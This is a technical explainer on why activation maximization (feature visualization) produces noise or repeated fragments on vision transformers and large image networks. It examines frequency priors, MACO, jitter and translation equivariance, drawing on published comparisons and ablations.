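# Why activation maximization fails on vision transformers and very large image models

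## Activation maximization, and how it fails on modern image models

Activation maximization, often called feature visualization, is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks a unit in a trained image network, such as a neuron, a channel, a class score or a direction in a layer, then holds the network's weights fixed and runs gradient ascent on the input image to increase that unit's activation. On convolutional networks of the mid-2010s, this produced pictures with recognizable fur, eyes, car bodies or whole birds. On vision transformers and many large recent networks, it mostly produces noise or repeated fragments.

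A simpler way to study a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. But photographs contain many things at once. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that fires for a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. If a search that starts from scratch also produces grass, it probably does. This argument requires a picture that people can read. Because the technique fails on newer networks, it loses its main advantage over photographs there.

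### The objective and one step of the search

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, state the usual objective, which in simplified notation is:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation on it, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a photograph. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the activation. The solution x* is the optimized image.

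The search usually starts from random noise. For a network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the image is a list of 150,528 numbers. A step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes the image and yields a(x). Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, then works backwards from the unit to the image. For each of the 150,528 numbers it gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. The program computes the same rates for the penalty, multiplies them by λ, subtracts them from the activation's rates and moves the image a small distance in the resulting direction:

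x_new = x + η [ ∇a(x) − λ∇R(x) ]

∇ is the list of rates and η is the step size. The next step starts from x_new. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps for each image in their study of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with 6.8 million parameters.

The resulting image depends on the unit chosen. A single neuron covers one location, while a channel applies the same detector across the whole image, so maximizing a channel rewards the pattern everywhere. For a class such as "goldfish", most researchers maximize the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, which also rises when the scores of rival classes fall. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the raw score, but maximizing it doesn't prevent another class's score from rising even faster.

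Even on GoogLeNet, optimizing with λ at zero and no other constraint fills the image with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and following the steepest increase in activation seldom leads to one.

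### Three families of image prior

Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is any penalty, constraint or random transformation that steers the search towards natural-looking images. Olah and colleagues distinguish three families of priors, from weak to strong.

Frequency penalties suppress fine detail. A high frequency is a brightness or colour that changes back and forth over a few pixels, and a low frequency is a change over a large part of the picture. The most common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximized the class "ATM" on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with different weights on total variation. Small weights gave noisy images and large weights blurry ones, and they note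 that the best weights vary widely between architectures and training sets. The Fourier parameterization optimizes an image's frequency components instead of its pixels and gives low frequencies more weight, which discourages fine patterns but still allows them. MACO, a related but stricter method from Fel and colleagues, holds the strength of every frequency at its average in real photographs.

Random transformations shift, scale, rotate or recolour the image before each forward pass. A pattern that excites the unit only in one exact alignment of pixels loses its effect at the next step, so the search favours patterns that still excite the unit after these changes. Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, scale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8. The random shift, called jitter, is the most widely used of these transformations.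 The method assumes that the network responds similarly to different views of the same picture, which may not hold equally well for every architecture.

The strongest priors are learned generators. Nguyen and colleagues used a second network, the generator, to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. They searched for the code that most activated the unit, passing the gradient from the unit back through the picture and the generator. Because the generator was trained to imitate photographs, the search could reach only pictures shaped by that training. The results looked far more lifelike than earlier optimized images, but it became hard to tell which details came from the unit and which from the generator.

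Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of ordinary photographs and half of altered ones. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters for one network, swapped colour channels for another and blur for the third. They used the same generator for all three, and the optimized images for the altered classes came out cut up, miscoloured or washed out, so the generator had not supplied everything. But all three networks shared the architecture of CaffeNet, the network whose activations the generator had learned to turn back into pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues moved to GoogLeNet and then to ResNet-50, image quality fell as the architecture grew less like CaffeNet's, though they could not rule out that the greater depth of those networks had weakened the gradient instead. A bad picture from a learned generator may therefore reflect a mismatch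 between generator and network, and a unit that gives a good picture might yield only noise without the generator. Fel and colleagues think the generator's contribution can't be separated from the network's. This is a serious defect when studying why transformers resist activation maximization, so the comparisons below leave out learned generators.

### How a vision transformer works

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which adapts the transformer architecture behind modern language models to images. The example here is one of the paper's networks, ViT-L/16, where "L" stands for "large" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

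The network cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches. Each patch holds 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the patch token. These tokens don't record where each patch was in the image, so the network adds to each one a learned vector for its place in the sequence, the position embedding. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn all spatial relations from data. The network also puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch.

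The tokens then pass through 24 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, every token produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. How closely one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first, so any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. Attention runs 16 times in parallel, with different learned matrices. The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It expands the token's 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 1,024. Both parts add their output to the token instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a classifier computes a score for every class from the class token. The whole network has 307 million parameters.

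A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each response depends on a limited neighbourhood, and shifting the input shifts the responses by the same amount. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these two properties, locality and translation equivariance, hold in every layer of a convolutional network but only in the feed-forward parts of a ViT. As a result, in their experiments, ViTs trained on the 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. They matched or beat those networks only when trained on 14 to 300 million images. A change of architecture has therefore often come with a larger network and more training data, which makes it easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another.

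Activation maximization carries over to a ViT with few changes. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) define a unit as one entry of the vector at a given layer, summed over all patches, which corresponds roughly to a channel in a convolutional network. But some image priors do not carry over. DeepInversion, a well-known method for convolutional networks, penalizes the image when the mean and variance of each channel drift from averages that the network's batch normalization layers stored during training, and a standard ViT has no such layers. Part of the gap between older and newer networks may therefore come from using tools developed on the older ones.

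### What failure looks like

One of three symptoms that recur in the literature is high-frequency noise, in which colours flip from pixel to pixel without forming any larger shape. It is still common. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating network. On every channel they used for tuning, the search ended in this noise unless it started from an image that already tended to activate that channel.

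Another symptom is repetition. The optimized image contains something readable, such as an eye or a patch of feathers, but repeats it dozens of times with no whole animal around it. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 2016 on CaffeNet, which has convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones and no attention. Codes from the fully connected layers, which draw on the whole image, gave coherent pictures, while codes from the convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments. They suggested that each number in a convolutional layer's code controls only a small area, so the search adjusts every area separately and nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four. Summing a unit's activation over all positions makes the problem worse, because each extra copy of a fragment raises the total.

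The last symptom is that neither people nor other networks recognise the result. This is the most useful test of the three because it does not depend on the network that produced the image. In an experiment by Fel and colleagues, 174 participants judged which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a unit more. Images from the Fourier parameterization did not help them significantly more than no images, and units of a ViT were significantly harder to judge than units of the convolutional networks ResNet50 and VGG16.

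Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Participants saw pictures that excite a unit strongly and pictures that excite it weakly, then chose which of two photographs would excite it more. When the strongly exciting pictures were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks, against 50 percent for guessing. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network, including GoogLeNet. The ViT and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, both did worse than GoogLeNet, which suggests that something besides attention makes recent networks hard to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues caution that researchers had tuned the method's settings mainly on GoogLeNet and that no generally accepted version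 existed for ViTs. They adjusted the number of steps and one other setting for each network but left the rest unchanged.

### The same failure on five networks

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It proposes a method that matches an image's internal activations to those of real photographs, and tests it against older methods, including activation maximization with the Fourier parameterization and with MACO. The tests used two vision transformers and three convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. The targets were the 1,000 ImageNet class scores, with three random starts for each class.

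The network that had produced each optimized image then classified it, and so did CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, CLIP compared each image with the names of all 1,000 classes, each in 80 phrasings such as "a photo of a [name]", and the closest class counted as its answer. Guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. As a baseline, CLIP also classified real ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

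| Network | Type | Fourier, own network | Fourier, CLIP | MACO, own network | MACO, CLIP | Real photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 25.3 | 1.7 | 44.3 | 3.9 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | transformer | 17.0 | 10.3 | 24.9 | 17.5 | 65.8 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 60.1 | 2.8 | 66.1 | 7.2 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | convolutional | 15.5 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 70.6 |
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 21.3 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 69.1 |

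CLIP names the right class for 1.7 percent of ViT-L/16's Fourier images, against about 65 percent of real photographs. The convolutional networks also do poorly, at 2.8 percent for ConvNeXt and 6.7 percent for ResNet50. A transformer, ViT-L/32, has the best score in the comparison under both Fourier and MACO, so the transformer architecture can't fully explain the failure.

The results do not follow network size either. DenseNet121 has about 8 million parameters, close to GoogLeNet, and its images do worse than those of ViT-L/32, which is nearly forty times larger. The two transformers have almost the same number of parameters and the same design apart from patch size, yet CLIP recognises the Fourier images of ViT-L/32 six times as often. One possible reason is that the CLIP model in this test also cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide, so it may respond to the same grid-bound patterns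 as ViT-L/32, but the comparison does not control for this. The effect of training is also unclear, because all five networks learned from the same photographs but their training recipes changed along with their architectures.

A network can misclassify most of the images optimized to raise its own class scores, partly because the objective raises one score without holding the others down. The random transformations probably contribute too. In both baselines, the search used random crops that covered about a quarter of the image on average, so the network seldom processed the whole image before the final test. Plug-In Inversion, by Ghiasi and colleagues, penalizes rival classes, and in the supplement to *VITAL* all five networks classify all of its images correctly. However, CLIP recognises only 2 percent of the Plug-In Inversion images from ConvNeXt. The fact that a network correctly classifies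 its own optimized images is therefore weak evidence that they show anything.

The CLIP scores also have limits. Görgün and colleagues found images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the convolutional networks easier to read, but CLIP's score for the Fourier images from ResNet50 dropped from 6.7 to 1.0 percent. Their baseline also differs from the 2017 recipe, using crops and added noise instead of shifts, rotations and scalings. Fel and colleagues ran the Fourier method with a fuller set of ten transformations, used six ImageNet classifiers as judges, and got much higher scores. The classifiers recognised between 25 and 62 percent of the images from a ViT, and between 20 and 64 percent of those from ResNetV2, a convolutional network. The measured failure rate evidently depends on the judge and the recipe, but both studies found similar results for the two kinds of network.

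### The candidate explanations

There are several possible explanations for these failures. Fel and colleagues argue that the image prior is too weak, because in very deep networks high-frequency patterns get past the Fourier parameterization's preference for low frequencies. Jitter may also help less on a transformer, because its attention layers and position embeddings do not guarantee that shifting an image simply shifts the response. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, would make a single unit respond to several unrelated things. Ghiasi and colleagues give a similar reason for the unreadable images they got from a ViT's queries, keys and values. High-norm tokens could disturb the search in large transformers such as DINOv2-G, DeiT3-L and OpenCLIP-L, where *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as prevalent. These are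 patch tokens whose vectors are many times longer than the others and contain little information about their own patch. Training may also teach networks to rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be altered by changes too small for people to see. In that case, the noise would accurately show what the unit detects. Finally, the search may drive a network into states that no photograph produces. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized face image raised a model's predicted response of the brain's face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

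## High-frequency noise: when the image prior is too weak

The noise in failed optimized images is high-frequency, so the most direct explanation is that the image prior doesn't restrain high frequencies enough on newer networks. Fel and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and offered MACO as the remedy. Judging their proposal requires knowing how much the usual prior, the Fourier parameterization, restrains high frequencies, which depends heavily on the optimizer.

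### What the frequency weight does to each step

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. Along a row of 224 pixels, a wave can complete between 1 and 112 cycles, since each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a wave with ten cycles is about a tenth as strong as a wave with one.

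The Fourier parameterization copies this pattern. The program stores a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a weight w before adding the waves up into an image. If f is the frequency and s is the wave's strength in the finished image, then:

s = w · z, with w = 1/f

Lucent, a software library for activation maximization, has a setting for the power of f in this weight, with a default of 1.

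The weight enters each step twice. Let g be the rate at which the activation would rise if the wave in the image grew slightly stronger. By the chain rule, the rate for the stored number z is w · g, so plain gradient ascent adds η · w · g to z. The program then multiplies that change by w again when it builds the image:

change in s = η · w² · g

If the unit is equally sensitive to the slowest and the fastest wave, the slowest grows 112², or 12,544, times as quickly. Without the weight, switching from pixels to waves would make no difference, because the waves describe the same image in other coordinates and plain gradient ascent would take the same path in both.

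In practice researchers seldom use plain gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A gradient that is 112 times smaller has a running average that is also 112 times smaller, so the division cancels one of the two factors of w. As long as a gradient keeps its sign, every z moves by about η per step whatever its frequency, and only the multiplication in building the image remains:

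change in s ≈ η · w

The advantage of the slowest wave over the fastest drops from 12,544 to 112. The table below shows the calculation for three waves, using the settings in *Feature Visualization* (a step size of 0.05 and 2,560 steps).

| Cycles across the image | Growth per step, plain gradient ascent | Growth per step, Adam | Total change after 2,560 Adam steps in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
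| 1 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 12.8 |
| 112 | 1/12,544 | 1/112 | 1.14 |

### How high frequencies can still pile up

High frequencies still form if the gradient pushes for them consistently, as *Feature Visualization* points out. In the table, the fastest wave ends up only as strong as the slowest wave is after 23 steps. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 wave components per colour channel, and about 80 percent of them lie above 56 cycles. Small contributions from these roughly 40,000 components add up to visible grain.

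If every wave received a steady push, Adam would make each one grow in proportion to 1/f, roughly the proportion found in photographs, so the image would not become unnatural. Excess high-frequency noise appears when low-frequency waves stop growing and high-frequency ones continue. The low-frequency waves may well stop first, because once the broad layout of the image suits the unit, their gradients change sign from step to step and the updates cancel out. If fine patterns keep raising the activation, each further step increases the share of noise. This argument rests only on the arithmetic of the method, so it shows that such a build-up is possible, not that it happens.

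*Feature Visualization* left open whether the weight improves images by changing where the search ends up or only by getting it there sooner. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow. But with all other priors switched off, the weight still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it changes where the search ends up. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains how this can happen although the objective stays the same. An objective has many peaks, each surrounded by a region from which the search climbs to it. A new parameterization enlarges some of these regions and shrinks others. On this account, the noisy peaks still exist under the Fourier parameterization but are harder to reach, so the same weight could fail on a network with more of them.

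Part of the noise comes from the gradient itself. Convolutional networks shrink their layers with pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, and with strided convolutions, which skip some. *Feature Visualization* shows that both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient during backpropagation. According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, most modern vision networks have these patterns, which may be why style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, worked well only on VGG, a convolutional network from 2014. Switching to the Fourier parameterization made style transfer work on a network that had given poor results before. So in 2018 the ordinary weight was strong enough to handle a noisier gradient than VGG's, at least for style transfer.

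### The spectrum of a ViT's optimized images

Fel and colleagues checked whether the weight still works on a vision transformer. Using the Fourier parameterization, they optimized ten images for each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet class scores. They measured the strength of every frequency in each image and compared the average with that of ImageNet's training photographs. The optimized images had far more energy in the high frequencies. They report that they did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG and LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, but they show no spectra for those networks.

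Fel and colleagues suspect that the weight fails because the network is deep. The measurement is consistent with this, but also with other explanations, because a ViT differs from LeNet and VGG in architecture, size, training data and training methods as well as depth. To isolate the effect of depth, one would need to train a series of networks that differ only in depth and compare their spectra. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), repeats the conjecture in almost the same words.

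### MACO: a fixed spectrum

MACO stands for magnitude constrained optimization. It relies on the fact that each wave has two properties, a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position, meaning where its light and dark bands fall. Edges and shapes appear where many waves line up, so they depend mostly on phase. Earlier experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects by phase much more than by magnitude. Fel and colleagues therefore fix the magnitudes and let the search change only the phases:

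x = F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) )

Here r is the list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image.

The program computes r once, by averaging the magnitude of each frequency over the photographs in ImageNet. It then draws a random phase for every wave. At each step it builds the image from r and the current phases, cuts out a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average, resizes the crop to the network's input size and adds a little random noise. The network processes the result, backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the phases, and the program changes the phases slightly in the direction that increases the objective. The magnitudes never change. The image after 256 steps is the optimized image.

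High frequencies can't accumulate in MACO, however long the search runs, because each wave keeps its starting strength. There is no penalty weight λ to tune, and the search adjusts half as many numbers. MACO also adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel over the whole run. Pixels with a small total hardly mattered to the unit, and MACO can make them transparent in the final picture.

### The scores on three networks

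Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier parameterization and with plain pixel optimization on three networks: a ViT, a convolutional ResNetV2 and FlexiViT, a ViT trained to handle patches of different sizes. For each network and method, they made 500 images, each for a different ImageNet class. The two older methods used ten kinds of random transformation, while MACO used only crops and noise.

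They scored the images in three ways. Plausibility is the distance between an optimized image and real photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of optimized images with a set of photographs, using the last layer of a separate network, Inception v3. Lower is better for both. The last column below gives the transfer score, the average percentage of images that the six outside classifiers recognised.

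| Network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Average transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | pixels | 1,866 | 247 | not reported |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250 | 40 |
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 231 | 81 |
| ViT | pixels | 1,920 | 269 | not reported |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 258 | 40 |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 242 | 64 |
| ResNetV2 | pixels | 1,933 | 346 | not reported |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318 | 38 |
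| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 313 | 91 |

The pixel and Fourier results support the conjecture that the frequency weight no longer works on large networks. Fourier images, made with the weight, were only 3 to 5 percent closer to real photographs in plausibility than pixel images, made without it, and on FlexiViT their FID was slightly worse. But the ResNetV2 did no better than the two transformers, so the cause of the failure is not specific to attention.

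MACO improved every score, but by very different amounts. On the ViT the plausibility distance fell by 40 percent and FID by only 6 percent. In the transfer test with the Fourier parameterization, other classifiers recognised about 40 percent of the images from each of the three networks. With MACO they recognised 91 percent of those from the ResNetV2, 81 percent from FlexiViT and 64 percent from the ViT. The smaller gains on the transformers suggest that high-frequency noise is not their main obstacle. If it were, removing it should help them at least as much as it helps a convolutional network. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the transformers, since all six classifiers were convolutional and may more easily recognise patterns from other convolutional networks. FlexiViT's score also shows that two transformers can differ almost as much as a transformer and a convolutional network.

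### What the ablation shows

Fel and colleagues ran an ablation of MACO on FlexiViT, removing parts of the method one after another to find out which of them matter. The removals accumulate down the MACO rows of the table. The last column is the raw class score, or logit.

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
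| MACO without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

These values can only be compared with each other because they are on a different scale from the earlier ones (MACO's plausibility on FlexiViT is 572 here but was 1,473 earlier).

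Removing the crops hurts most, raising FID by 91 points. Removing the noise as well leaves only MACO's fixed spectrum, which performs about as badly as the bare Fourier parameterization, with slightly better plausibility (707 against 736) and slightly worse FID (324.5 against 312.5). This counts against the explanation that an unnatural spectrum makes the images bad, because correcting the spectrum alone should then have clearly improved them.

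The ablation never combines the Fourier parameterization with crops and noise, so it does not show how much the fixed spectrum adds once those two transformations are in place. The comparison by Görgün and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, since both of their baselines used random crops. CLIP recognised more of MACO's images for every network, but by at most about 7 percentage points.

In most of the table, images that excite the unit more look less natural. The versions without crops or other transformations reach class scores of 8 to 12 with poor plausibility and FID, while the complete MACO reaches 5.12 with good values on both. The Fourier parameterization with its transformations is an exception, because its images score only 3.22 and are still less natural than MACO's.

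Without transformations, a weak prior does seem to let the search reach noisy images with very high activations, as the Fourier images reach 12.4. With transformations, they reach only 3.22, below the 5.12 that MACO achieves under a stricter constraint, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The Fourier parameterization can represent practically any image, including those MACO finds, so better images were available and the search did not find them. The prior was strong enough to hold the activation down, but it did not lead to anything recognisable. However, the search with transformations maximizes the average score over many altered copies of an image, and an image that does well on that average need not have the highest score when left unaltered. The ten Fourier transformations also differed from MACO's two, so the gap may partly reflect that choice.

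### Whether the images help people

Networks can give high scores to images that mean nothing to a person, so the experiment by Fel and colleagues with 174 participants is an important check. Each participant completed 57 trials. Each trial used two versions of a photograph, with a square hiding a different part in each. One square covered the part that mattered most to the unit, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. In a pilot, the second square had often landed on the background, and people who saw no optimized images were right 83 percent of the time.

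The units were class scores for 19 objects, such as a peacock, a hot dog and an obelisk, in a ViT, a ResNet50 and a VGG16. Each participant saw either no images or only one kind, which was Fourier, MACO with transparency, or MACO without transparency. Compared with no images, MACO images with transparency doubled the odds of a correct answer, and those without transparency multiplied the odds by 2.5. The odds ratio for Fourier images works out to about 1.3, which was not statistically significant.

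The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet50 and 1.4 times higher for VGG16 than for the ViT, but the analysis does not show that optimized images from a ViT are worse. Fel and colleagues fitted one statistical model in which the effect of each kind of help could vary between networks and one in which it could not, and the simpler model did marginally better. In that model, the ViT is harder by the same amount in every condition, including the one with no images, so at least part of the difficulty lies in guessing what a ViT attends to in a photograph.

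The result for the convolutional networks doesn't fit an explanation based on depth. Participants did slightly better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, which has about a third as many layers, although the difference narrowly missed significance. This comparison also covers all conditions, so it is weak evidence about the noise in either network's images.

### Symptom or cause

The spectrum of the finished images can't show why they contain too much high-frequency content. The prior's weight may be too low, or the network's activation may rise so steeply for fine patterns that almost any weight would be too low. What makes a network respond this way is a separate question, and the explanations involve how it was trained and what it uses to classify images.

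Raising Lucent's setting for the power of f from 1 to 2 would test whether the prior is too weak. The change would increase the slowest wave's advantage under Adam from 112 to 12,544. If the ViT's images then became readable, the prior was too weak, but if they only became smooth, the problem is elsewhere. The ablation by Fel and colleagues does not include this run. Ghiasi and colleagues' total variation experiment on a ResNet-50 gives some reason to doubt that a stronger prior would be enough, since small penalties left noise and large ones left blur.

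MACO shows that a natural spectrum is not enough. Its search begins with random phases and the average magnitudes of real photographs, so the starting image already has the spectrum that the optimized ViT images lacked, but it shows only cloudy texture. Everything recognisable has to come from the phases, and on large transformers the search often fails to find good ones. In the comparison by Görgün and colleagues, MACO's FID on ViT-L/32 was 2,319, worse than the Fourier parameterization's 1,983, and its images still consisted of repeated fragments that were hard to interpret. A fixed spectrum does little to prevent such repetition because magnitudes record only how strong each wave is over the whole picture. Many copies of a feather scattered irregularly can have much the same magnitudes as one large bird.

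Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, optimized images in the Fourier domain for three convolutional networks and for ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86 million parameters. All four networks gave red and black spots for the class "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The ViT's images showed another kind of failure. They were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines, but they were not simply noise. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to attention. However, they judged the images by eye, and the ViT was more than three times as large as the biggest convolutional network, so the effects of architecture and size can't be separated. Their published formula also has no frequency weight, which makes it hard to tell how strong the prior was.

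A stricter prior can also suppress fine patterns that some units really do respond to. Zhu and Cangelosi found dots, lines and stripes in the optimized images for the first two layers of ViT-B/16, and an average spectrum leaves little room for a strong, regular stripe. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) calls MACO "over-constrained" for changing a real photograph to excite a chosen unit in GoogLeNet. Optimizing pixels produced adversarial noise, while the Fourier parameterization and MACO both produced meaningful changes. But MACO's images, whose magnitudes were fixed at those of the starting photograph, were slightly noisier and had less contrast, so the paper favors the ordinary Fourier parameterization for this network. That comparison was made by eye on a small convolutional network,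 and the paper still describes MACO as suitable for deeper ones.

Fel and colleagues mention in passing that high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Such training can leave the architecture, depth and image prior unchanged, so a prior that is too weak for one network may be strong enough for another of the same design. This is the strongest hint that the noise comes partly from the network.

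## Shifting the image: jitter and translation equivariance

Jitter reduces noise differently from the Fourier parameterization, by randomly shifting the image so that its alignment with the network's grid changes each time. According to the history in *Feature Visualization*, Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced jitter in 2015, and many later recipes include it.

The usual explanation for why jitter works is translation equivariance. An eye shifted by five pixels still excites an eye detector, so successive steps keep strengthening the eye, while noise tied to one alignment does not build up. A vision transformer has no built-in equivariance, so its response to the eye may also change with the shift, and jitter would then wash out the eye along with the noise. If so, the architecture would cause the failure, whatever the network's size or training.

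### What jitter does to the gradient

Write S_d x for the image x shifted by d pixels. One step of the search with jitter is then:

x_new = x + η · S_−d [ ∇a(S_d x) ]

The network processes the shifted image, backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to that image, and the program shifts the gradient back before adding it to x.

Suppose part of the gradient is a stripe pattern caused by the network's own strided layers. With a stride of 2, its values along a row of pixels might be +1, −1, +1, −1. This pattern stays fixed relative to the network, so when the gradient is shifted back onto the image, the pattern starts with +1 after an even shift and −1 after an odd one. Over many steps, the two cancel. More generally, a pattern that repeats every s pixels averages out to a flat value once the shifts have covered s neighbouring positions evenly. But the gradient for an eye moves with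 the eye. If the shift puts the eye five pixels further right, its gradient also appears five pixels further right, and shifting back returns it to the same place on the image, so these contributions add up.

Jitter does not remove repeated fragments, because a shift moves all the copies together. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a version that keeps a canvas of 272 by 272 pixels and optimizes a random window of 227 by 227 at each step. The images were often crisp, but the repeated fragments and unnatural colours remained.

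### How far each architecture tolerates a shift

A convolutional network is guaranteed to be translation equivariant only when the image shifts by a multiple of the network's total stride. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid of responses, so its total stride is 32. If the image shifts by 32 pixels, every response moves by one cell. The class score depends on the average over all 49 cells, so it stays the same except for border effects. If the image shifts by 5 pixels, the strided layers sample it at different points, and the responses can change. Across horizontal and vertical shifts, the exact guarantee covers only one in 32 × 32 = 1,024 alignments.

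For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, the token for patch i starts out as:

token_i = E · patch_i + pos_i

E is the learned matrix that turns the patch's pixels into a vector, and pos_i is the position embedding. If the image shifts by exactly 16 pixels, each patch's contents move intact to the next place in the grid. E gives the same vector, but the network adds a different position embedding to it, so the queries and keys in the first attention layer change. Without position embeddings, the order of the patches would not affect attention, and a sum over all the patch outputs would stay the same apart from changes at the border.

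A shift of 5 pixels is more disruptive. Each patch keeps 11 of its 16 pixel columns, in new positions, and takes the other 5 from its neighbour. Because E has a separate weight for each position, a thin vertical line is multiplied by different weights after the shift. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this patch embedding is a convolution with a filter 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16. It therefore breaks equivariance for the same reason as the strided layers in a ResNet, but in one large step instead of several small ones with overlapping filters.

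*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) also identifies the patch embedding and the absolute position embeddings as the parts of a standard ViT that break equivariance. Many ViT variants break it in another way, by applying attention to only a sample of the tokens to save computation.

Most jitter shifts change which pixels a ViT groups into each patch. Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe for ViTs shifts the image by at most 32 pixels in each direction. Only 25 of the 4,225 whole-pixel shifts in that range leave the patches of a ViT-B/16 intact, so if all are equally likely, the patches stay intact about 0.6% of the time.

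### Exact invariance would make jitter useless

The usual account implies that jitter works better the more equivariant the network is. Taken to its limit, this fails. Suppose the objective doesn't change under any shift, so that a(S_d x) = a(x) for every image and every d. Taking the gradient of both sides gives:

S_−d [ ∇a(S_d x) ] = ∇a(x)

The step with jitter (left side) is identical to the step without it (right side), so jitter has no effect. A noise pattern that excites such a unit does so at every position, so shifting the image cannot remove it.

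Jitter can therefore help only where invariance is imperfect. On average, it optimizes ā(x), the mean activation over all shifts, instead of a(x), the activation of the unshifted image. The search then no longer optimizes r(x) = a(x) − ā(x), the part of the activation that depends on alignment. This helps if r comes mostly from noise and ā mostly from the feature, but it does harm if the feature also depends on alignment. Jitter removes more in a less equivariant network, but this doesn't necessarily improve the image.

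Researchers could use networks trained by Michaeli and Soudry to test whether alignment with the patch grid causes the noise. Some of their XCiT transformers have a patch embedding that chooses its sampling grid from the image content. When they shifted test images by whole pixels, moving pixels that left one edge to the opposite edge, these networks' predictions never changed. Jittering an image this way should therefore not change its class score on such a network. If the network's optimized images were still noisy, grid alignment would not be the source of the noise.

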